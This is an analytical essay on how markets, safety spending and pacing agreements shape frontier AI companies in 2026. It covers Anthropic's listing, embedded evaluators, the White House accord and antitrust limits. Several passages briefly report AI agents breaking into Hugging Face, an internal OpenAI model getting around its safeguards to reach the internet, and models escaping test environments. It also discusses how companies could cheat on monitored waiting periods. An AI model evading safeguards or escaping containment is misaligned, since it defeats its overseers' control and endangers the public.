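Anthropic and OpenAI resemble Zhipu more than Alibaba because most of their revenue comes from AI models. In the same period, futures tied to their expected share prices fell by 1.8 percent for Anthropic and 5.0 percent for OpenAI. These figures are rough because the futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges and may have had few traders.

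The threat of such losses could easily outweigh the fines described in earlier sections. Suppose a month of extra testing carries a 5 percent chance that a rival will release a comparable model first, which would cost the $2 trillion company 2.8 percent of its value. The expected loss is $2.8 billion, nearly twice the maximum EU fine for the company with $50 billion in revenue. This loss is already counted in the first-mover advantage, because a share price reflects the profits that investors expect a lead to bring. But managers and employees who own shares see the loss immediately when the price falls.

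### Valuing companies that are not listed

Funding rounds provide occasional valuations of unlisted companies. Anthropic's investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026, when its annualized revenue was about $14 billion. At its next round, they valued it at $965 billion, and in May it reported annualized revenue of $47 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ratio of valuation to revenue fell from 27 to 21, so sales growth is enough to explain the higher valuation, without assuming that investors paid extra for impressive demonstrations.

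Capability still mattered, because customers pay for it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock market filing, connects Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared poorly with competitors'. Prediction markets lowered the company's valuation by about 4 percent in response to the revenue figures. Investors can reward capability this way without knowing anything about AI, since they only have to watch sales.

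### Whether investors punish safety failures

Investors could also give companies a financial reason to be safe by selling shares in careless ones. Some evidence suggests they do this with companies that use AI. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21 percent at five American financial companies after AI incidents. With only five companies, one company's large loss could account for most of that average. The rest of the industry lost only 0.13 percent over three days, so investors seem to have blamed the company involved far more than its competitors. If they treated frontier companies the same way, a careless company's violations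 would hurt a careful company less than in the two-company example, where each violation hurt both equally.

The best-known case at a frontier company again involves Google, which in February 2024 stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after users found that it drew historical figures with the wrong race or sex. Two trading days later, Alphabet's market value fell by about 4.4 percent, or $90 billion, while the S&P 500 fell by less than half a percent. As with Bard, though, investors may have worried less about harm to users than about Google's ability to make a product that people wanted.

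Market reactions to accidents in testing are harder to study because OpenAI was unlisted when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic's shares did not start trading until November. The cryptocurrency futures are a possible measure, but a few traders can move their prices.

Interest rates on government bonds offer a hint of whether investors fear more extreme dangers. If investors thought that a new model made human extinction more likely, they would have less reason to save for the future, so the interest rate on long-term bonds should rise. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US bonds around the time of 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Rates instead fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated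 around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner.

In the simplest version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, the average AI release lowered investors' estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or an economy so rich that nobody needs savings) by about 0.1 percentage points. They also consider explanations unrelated to danger, such as the possibility that AI will improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Their results show no sign that new models alarm investors, but they do not show that investors think the models are safe.

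According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), rates rose instead for models with downloadable weights. Investors could have seen these models as more dangerous because developers cannot recall them, or they could equally have expected faster growth. For 30-year inflation-protected bonds, the rise could have been due to chance.

Investors can only react to what they know. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites evidence that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. AI companies send their incident reports to regulators in California and the EU, but the public does not see them. Publishing these reports might help, though injury counts are much easier to compare across companies than the chance of losing control of a model.

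Even a fully informed investor would ignore some of the danger, because a share price reflects harm to the public only to the extent that the company expects to pay for it. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues considered developers and governments most responsible for dealing with AI's risks, but users and the public most vulnerable to them.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October 2026 devotes 90 pages to risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

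A company has a legal reason to include such a warning, because shareholders cannot easily sue over a danger it told them about. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company gave far less attention to risks for everyone else. This imbalance is unsurprising, because securities law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, but it means that a prospectus cannot replace a safety report.

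Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic said it would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic also expected to lose to its rivals if it could not "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound as much like a normal business as possible. If that is right, Anthropic expected investors to dislike hearing that safety would cost them money.

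Outside shareholders have little formal power over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people it affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, so outside shareholders could not force faster releases by their votes alone.

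They could still sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive for Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion and its cash before the listing at $131 billion. The listing and a private placement reportedly raised another $119.5 billion. The cash and the new money together cover less than a third of the commitments. The company expects revenue to pay for much of the rest, but it has a strong reason to keep investors confident that its models will sell.

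Public warnings did not stop investors from buying. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and said that frontier companies were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. The record listing followed two months later. Investors might have paid more without the warnings, so the listing does not prove that they ignored them.

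### Why rewarding capability can reduce safety work

Investors, customers and managers can see a benchmark score, but the result of good safety work is often an accident that does not happen. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this kind of imbalance in a 1991 paper on workers with several tasks. If an employer can measure only one task and rewards it strongly, workers put more effort into that task and less into the others. For example, paying teachers for their students' test scores can lead them to neglect the students' curiosity and character. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage than to reward only what is easy to measure.

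A small example applies this to a frontier company. The company spends x on capability and s on safety out of a fixed budget. Capability brings it a return of a√x and safety a return of b√s. The square roots mean that each extra dollar spent on a task brings less than the one before. The company does best when the last dollar brings the same return in both uses:

a/(2√x) = b/(2√s).

Safety's share of the budget is then b²/(a² + b²). If a is twice b, the company spends a fifth of its budget on safety. If the market doubles its reward for capability, so that a is four times b, the share falls to one seventeenth, or about 6 percent.

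| | Spending on capability | Spending on safety | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2b, budget of 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| a = 4b, budget of 100 | 94.1 | 5.9 | 6% |
| a = 4b, budget of 400 | 376.5 | 23.5 | 6% |

In the last row, investors' enthusiasm has also quadrupled the budget. The company now spends more on safety than it did at the start, although safety's share is much smaller. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so a budget measured in computing power would quadruple in a year. A company's claim that it spends more on safety than ever can therefore be true even when its critics are right that safety is losing ground.

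Which figure matters depends on the type of safety work. A method for detecting deception may work on many models, so absolute spending is the better guide for that kind of research. But more models with more abilities need more tests. If testing has to grow in proportion to spending on capability, the company in the last row is doing about a quarter as much testing, relative to the need, as it did before.

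In this example, spending on safety falls as the reward for capability rises only because the budget is limited. If the company could raise as much money as it wanted at a cost of r per dollar, it would spend b²/(4r²) on safety however large the reward for capability became. The leading companies are no longer very short of money, but they are short of chips, experienced researchers and time before a release. Investors' rewards should therefore do the most harm to safety work that needs those resources.

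Some work serves both safety and commercial goals. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so market rewards for capability can fund it. The two goals conflict more over tests of whether a model could help build a weapon, since customers gain little from these tests and a bad result may delay the release.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Frontier companies do this when they set up separate safety teams, but those teams still have to request chips from the same supply. A regulator could instead set a minimum for safety spending, but in Gan's model racing companies would respond by speeding up, which would cancel part of the benefit.

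### Evidence on staff, computing power and testing time

Outsiders have no consistent figures for how much frontier companies spend on safety. Much of what they know comes from former employees, and most of it concerns OpenAI.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured, over four years, to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI dissolved the team, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that it had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

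OpenAI could have kept this promise while the share of its computing power devoted to safety fell. The promise covered 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, so if its total supply then quadrupled, the promised amount would be 5 percent of the new total.

Staff numbers also support this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the company's roughly 30 specialists in the safety of very advanced AI had left. OpenAI said it was proud of its record of building capable and safe systems. That count may leave out people elsewhere in the company who do safety work, and some of those who left moved to Anthropic to do the same work.

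Employees told the Washington Post in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. The company admitted the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

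Automation could explain part of the change. A week with thousands of automated tests may reveal more than a month of testing by hand. But one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Automated tests are also best at finding problems that someone has already thought of.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, the experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies each got a D or D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses humans. OpenAI had received a C that summer, and its improvement is weak evidence against a steady decline.

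The index grades policies, public disclosures and answers to a survey. A company could raise its grade by publishing a better document without hiring anyone or running another test. A company that keeps good security work secret could get a lower grade than it deserves. The panel's judgment also reflects its members' views about which risks matter.

None of this proves that investors caused companies to neglect safety. OpenAI was not publicly traded in 2024, and pressure to win customers could have had the same effect. The company was also growing very quickly, and fast-growing organizations often break promises because they are disorganized. Researchers would need comparable figures on safety spending from before and after a company's listing to isolate the effect of the stock market. Anthropic's listing would allow this comparison if the company published the figures.

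Safety spending can also rise sharply after an accident, as OpenAI's spending on monitoring did after the attack on Hugging Face. In the example, a visible accident raises b, the return on safety. The effect may fade as people forget the accident.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei thinks a company can raise the return on safety without waiting for an accident. In the "race to the top", responsible practices attract recruits, and rivals copy those practices to compete for the same recruits. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence. If these rewards for safety double whenever the reward for capability doubles, safety's share stays at 20 percent.

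Recruiting is probably the strongest part of the argument, because researchers are scarce and a few of them can make a large difference. For example, if a good reputation lets a company hire 100 researchers for $500,000 a year less each, it saves $50 million a year. That would pay for about six weeks of delay at the $7.7 million a week in the SB 53 example, but it would not cover even one day of a delay that risked losing a lead worth billions.

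One case supports both sides. The State of AI reports that the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, whom it names as Coxon, had joined that year because of the company's reputation for safety. By the same account, one of Coxon's concerns was that Anthropic's safety work, though sincere, was hard to protect when competitors were moving.

Recruits and customers also reward the safety work they can see. A published framework or a well-known research team impresses applicants, who cannot tell whether engineers spent enough time on an internal test. By Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, a company competing for a good reputation may neglect the less visible work. Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem if they reported on that work too.

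Amodei concedes that commercial competition also drives a "very real" race to the bottom. He says that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy because the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public." A defender could reply that a company needs money to stay near the frontier, where it has the most influence. That may be true, but almost any commercial decision could be justified this way, so outsiders need other evidence to judge whether the strategy is working. They could check whether rivals adopt practices that slow them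 down as readily as those that only require them to write a report.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors, but did not sell it to the general public. Instead, it gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The public first got access to a model of this class in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with stronger safeguards.

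The company was, in part, giving up sales for safety. Defenders got time to repair their software before attackers could use a similar model. At May's annualized revenue of $47 billion, a model that raised sales by 2 percent would have brought in about $157 million over two months, and one that raised them by 10 percent would have brought in about $783 million.

But when Anthropic said that the model was too dangerous to sell, it also told investors, recruits and future customers how capable the model was, and the partners who tested it could vouch for this. Anthropic was worth $965 billion at its next funding round. If the restricted release had raised that value by 0.1 percent, the gain would have exceeded either estimate of the lost sales. Nobody has measured the actual effect, and doing so would be very difficult because the company's revenue was growing so fast.

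There was therefore some reason to suspect a marketing exercise. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, putting it about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence that it was much better at finding flaws in practice was less clear. Anthropic had not made up the danger, and it could have made the decision sincerely even if it also profited from it.

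A shortage of chips may also have been a reason to limit access. Frontier models take a lot of computing power to run, and a company without enough chips loses less by limiting access. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand.

Mythos Preview is the most favorable case for the race to the top, because the same decision protected the public and impressed the market. It is little evidence of how Anthropic would act if safety required it to delay an ordinary model for extra tests. Announcing such a delay could suggest to investors that the model was unreliable or late, and a rival could use the time to release its own.

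## Agreements to slow down together

Anthropic acted alone when it held back Mythos Preview, and a rival could have started selling a similar model the following week. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several frontier companies said they wanted to slow down together. They called this pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

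Staff at AI companies had already asked for something similar in July, according to Fortune (2026), when they signed a letter calling for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A company would be in an assurance game if it could see its rivals slowing down, and under a common rule if they were all forced to.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

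He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. Current models can teach them a great deal, and he thinks that even an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
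2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step is the only one Anthropic promised to take alone. Evaluators take up staff time and learn some of the company's secrets, but unlike the other two steps, working with them would not by itself slow the company down.

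Parekh (2026) recalls in *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan and its sequel, that rival chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all supported Amodei within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. Hassabis had published his own proposal in July, which Altman, Nadella and Musk praised, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

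Their support required little of them at the time. The second step needed help from a government that dismissed the idea as a hoax, so an executive could endorse a slowdown without expecting to carry one out. OpenAI's actions are better evidence than these endorsements. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. But the company was responding to its own accident, so the delay is weak evidence of whether it would slow down because a rival had.

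### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October, Anthropic set out the terms of its first arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees have much the same access as Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. An agreed scope means a company can be completely open about one project while hiding another.

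Within weeks, METR published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A doubling is one of the thresholds for the strictest promises in Anthropic's policy. If METR was measuring the same thing, Anthropic was close to that threshold, and the public learned this from METR rather than from the company. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors may have taken the finding as a sign of strength.

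Amodei and Anthropic both compare these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change its behavior, while METR can only report what it finds. But supervisors can be slow to use this power. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them.

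### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is two pages long. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

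| Layer | What the company promises |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
| Internal team | To have staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent organization assess whether the controls work |
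| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee all of this and receive the auditors' reports |

The first layer covers the kind of accident that happened at Hugging Face. Mascellino notes that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which models got out of a test environment. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

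The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. A company that falsely claimed to follow the accord could still face a lawsuit for misleading the public, as OpenAI does in California over other safety claims. The administration had also taken Anthropic's models off the market three months earlier without a published rule, so the companies may not have considered a promise to the president entirely voluntary.

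The accord also sets no limit on speed, which is why Gan's model predicts that the race would continue as before. The lack of a limit probably made the accord easier to sign. Huang, who had opposed Amodei's plan less than three weeks earlier, could sign without changing his mind. Zuckerberg described the accord to reporters as "a start."

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. They agreed on a deadline of December 31, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must have both its internal team and its auditor by then, but that there is still no penalty for being late. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and Stan (2026) reports in *White House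 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the board reviews also have a January date.

The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before they agree on the standards. An auditor could use that month to help write stricter standards. But a company that knows who will inspect it and helps decide what counts as passing is unlikely to fail its first inspection.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

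Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating a confidential draft law in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft did not require outside evaluators to have a license. Its strongest sanction was blocking a model, which required the government to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

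The test for blocking a model is strict. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, the government would have had trouble proving that a catastrophe was imminent. But Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, since in June it had lost two models because of a private letter, and the government never published the evidence behind it. A court hearing would protect a company from an arbitrary order, but it would leave a dangerous model in use during the case.

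On November 30, Amodei published a sequel to his September essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Parekh summarizes what each would require of companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessments** whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing** by the government or licensed third parties, with the power to block releases and internal training.
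- **Embedded evaluators** inside each company.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement**, in the form of a waiting period before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier**, through capability thresholds that block the training or deployment of a model without matching gains in safety and security.

On all three of the disputed points, these principles are stricter than the leaked bill:

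| | Leaked bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need no license | Must have a license, unless the government does the testing |
| Blocking a model | Requires proof in court of an imminent catastrophe | Possible after mandatory testing, for internal training as well as releases |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | States can go further in most areas |

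The criticism may have changed Anthropic's position, or the company may have asked Congress for less than it wanted because it thought a modest bill could pass. It is also easier to propose strict rules in an essay than in a bill, which needs votes. The revised bill will be better evidence of what the company would accept.

Amodei adds that complying with such a law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz agrees with him on this and on leaving states free to act. These provisions would preserve the expected penalty from courts, which is far larger than SB 53's fine.

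### How much a waiting period slows a company

Anthropic has adopted some of these measures on its own. Its wait is 14 days, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The wait covers only research that makes future models more capable, so safety and security teams can use a new model immediately.

A waiting period delays a company by less than its length, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose a new model lets them work 20 percent faster than the old one did. In a 60-day wait, they finish what would have taken them 50 days with the new model, so they lose 10 days. The loss is greater if the new model is a bigger improvement:

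| Gain in research speed from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The wait therefore slows a company little in ordinary times and more when self-improvement is fast, which is when Amodei wants it to work. But at three new AI models a year, even the longest wait in the table would slow a company by only about four and a half months a year. The year or two that Amodei hopes to gain would have to come mostly from the fifth principle. That principle resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where capability may grow only as fast as safety. Everyone in their model knows how fast that is, but real companies and regulators would have to agree on what counts as a matching gain in safety, and no accepted measure exists.

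Anthropic gave up more with its other steps. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company's next model is delayed by six weeks and will start training in January at the earliest. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and pointed out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

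Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so rivals can't count on them lasting. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors did not mind.

Altman and Brockman published their own essay the same day, proposing shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A company close to such a limit would have to stop while its rivals caught up, whereas the waiting period in Amodei's speed limit would mainly affect companies that rely heavily on AI for their research. Because each rule would disadvantage some companies more than others, both companies may sincerely want a common rule and still disagree for a long time about which one.

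### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

Competition law makes Amodei's second step difficult. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat agreements among competitors to limit output as one of the worst kinds. Anthropic breaks no antitrust law if it decides by itself to wait until January to train its next model, but if it agrees with OpenAI and Google that none of them will train a new model before then, the three may be restricting output together. A company can be fined $100 million or more, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for secret deals on prices, bids or customers, but company lawyers still have to consider customers' lawsuits.

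A safety motive may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that it had to forbid its members to compete on price because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument, holding that Congress had already decided in favor of competition and that an industry could not exempt itself on grounds of safety. An agreement on the pace of AI development is somewhat different, since it concerns the danger of the product itself, but no company would want to be the one to test this in court.

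*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that if one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that company pauses and the others stop similar work too, until they understand the problem. Alaga and Schuett considered the idea promising but named antitrust law as a major obstacle.

Some cooperation is fairly safe under antitrust law. Companies can normally share information about security flaws and agree on how to test a model, provided that they don't discuss prices or release dates. The regular meetings under the White House accord are probably safe too, though Huang's remark that the companies are "moving together as one" could suggest broader coordination. Companies can also lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development, even though they could not safely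 agree on such a limit between themselves.

Amodei says that some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. This support could take several forms:

- The Justice Department can tell companies in a letter that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan. The letter does not bind customers or states, which can still sue.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and companies that keep to an approved agreement have a defense against antitrust claims.
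- Congress can pass a specific exemption for agreements on AI safety.
- Congress can set the limit itself, in which case the companies only have to obey it and need no agreement.

Opponents of an exemption reply that it would protect a cartel. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year improving their models, mostly just to keep the customers they already have. If they agree to halve the pace, each saves $5 billion, while their customers wait longer for better models and probably pay more for the old ones. Both companies would profit from this deal even if AI were safe, so their support for it would not be evidence that AI is dangerous.

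In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. The carmakers' agreement held back a safety improvement, whereas AI companies say theirs would promote safety. But an agreement to slow down could also delay safety features that are expensive to build, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it did.

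The objection is strong against a broad exemption that lets the companies set their own pace. It is weaker against a narrow exemption that expires after a year or two, requires the companies to publish their agreement, and bars them from discussing prices or customers. It hardly applies to a limit set by Congress, which is a good reason to prefer legislation if Congress can pass it. In September, Congress seemed unlikely to pass it soon. Duball described Congress as deadlocked and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation.

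### Catching a company that cheats in secret

An agreement also has to hold when companies are tempted to break it. In the two-company example, a company got the highest payoff by violating the rule while its rival complied. Violating the rule is more attractive in secret because the rival does not respond.

Suppose three equal companies agree to wait 60 days before training each new model. A company that secretly skips three of these waits gets about six months ahead. In Gan's model, this raises its chance of winning the commercial prize from 33 to 44 percent if the other two comply, and from 24 to 33 percent if they also cheat. A company therefore gains more from cheating when the others comply (11 percentage points) than when they cheat (9 points).

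How far ahead a company can get by cheating depends on how often evaluators catch it. If they have a 10 percent chance of noticing each skipped wait, a company gets away with nine on average before they catch it, and gains 540 days. At 50 percent, it gets away with one on average and gains 60 days. At 90 percent, the average gain is about a week, which gives a company little reason to risk a scandal.

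Some violations are much easier to detect than others. An embedded evaluator with access to a company's records could probably tell when a large training run started and how much computing power it used, and could check which models the staff and their AI agents were using on a given day. Most frontier companies rent their chips, so the chips' owners could confirm that a company was not training a second model elsewhere.

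Checking what the work was for would be much harder. Anthropic allows its safety teams to use a new model during the 14 days. If they use it to find faults in the code that trains models, they make the next model safer and probably more capable. An evaluator would have to judge each project, often by asking the people who wanted to do it. Nobody can inspect ideas that researchers develop on paper and try out after the wait is over.

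Rivals also need to hear about a violation quickly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing fails if companies learn about each other's progress too late, so OpenAI's right to request a delay in publication could matter more than it seems. METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic and could warn each about the other. Alaga and Schuett discuss a version of their scheme in which several companies share an auditor. But a go-between that tells rivals how fast the others are moving can also help a cartel work, and companies have broken antitrust law by coordinating through a shared supplier or adviser. It is probably safest for evaluators to report violations to a regulator, or to everyone at once.

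### Whom an agreement would favor

Karpf objects to Anthropic deciding the pace of the race, because it is winning. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front and has longer to profit from its current models. But Karpf also calls the status quo, in which a few unrestrained companies race for customers and investors, "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes."

Whether a slowdown would help the leader depends on the rule. A limit that delays every company by the same number of days keeps them in the same order. A limit that applies only to models that advance the frontier, like Anthropic's 14-day wait, sets the leader back most. If the leader is three months ahead and has to postpone its next model by two months, a follower that does not have to wait closes two thirds of the gap. Anthropic's voluntary delays also set it back relative to rivals, who don't have to match them,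 which counts against the suspicion that the company is only protecting its lead.

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Huang and Zuckerberg feared, even before Amodei's essay, that concentrated control over AI would empower a small group of gatekeepers. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells more chips when more companies are racing and Meta has been trying to catch up. Even so, the rules would weigh most on smaller companies, as in California, and a frontier company that helps write the standards will naturally find those based on its own practices easiest to meet. Limiting the rules to companies at or near the frontier, as Amodei proposes, reduces the problem until a newcomer gets close to the frontier.

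The critics' strongest argument is that companies should not choose their own auditors. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no auditors, which leaves the choice to the companies. Suppose four auditors catch 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of faults. If a regulator assigns them at random, they catch half of all faults on average, but if every company picks the most lenient auditor, the share falls to a fifth.

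An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this is a real danger. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories that normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Judging whether a model is safe is much harder than measuring smoke, so an AI auditor who wanted to please a client could do so even more easily. METR's right to publish without Anthropic's approval is some protection. Assigning evaluators and paying them from a common fund would be better, and the companies could do this without waiting for a law.

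Mowshowitz objects that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so a "race to the top" that brings every company up to them would not be worth the extra speed it encourages. The accord also does not provide legal liability, regulation or a change in the race itself. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks all three are needed to reduce AI's harms.

### Developers in China

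None of these agreements binds a Chinese company. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, and he rejects a complete pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. The lead among released models may be smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best models that American companies were selling in early December, but those companies also have stronger unreleased models.

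If Chinese developers kept their present speed, a legal waiting period that delayed American companies by 30 days a year would erase a 12-month lead in 12 years. A delay of 135 days a year, the most in the earlier example, would erase a 6-month lead in about 16 months. The objection is therefore weak against a short wait and much stronger against the delay of several years that achieves most of the benefit in Gan's model.

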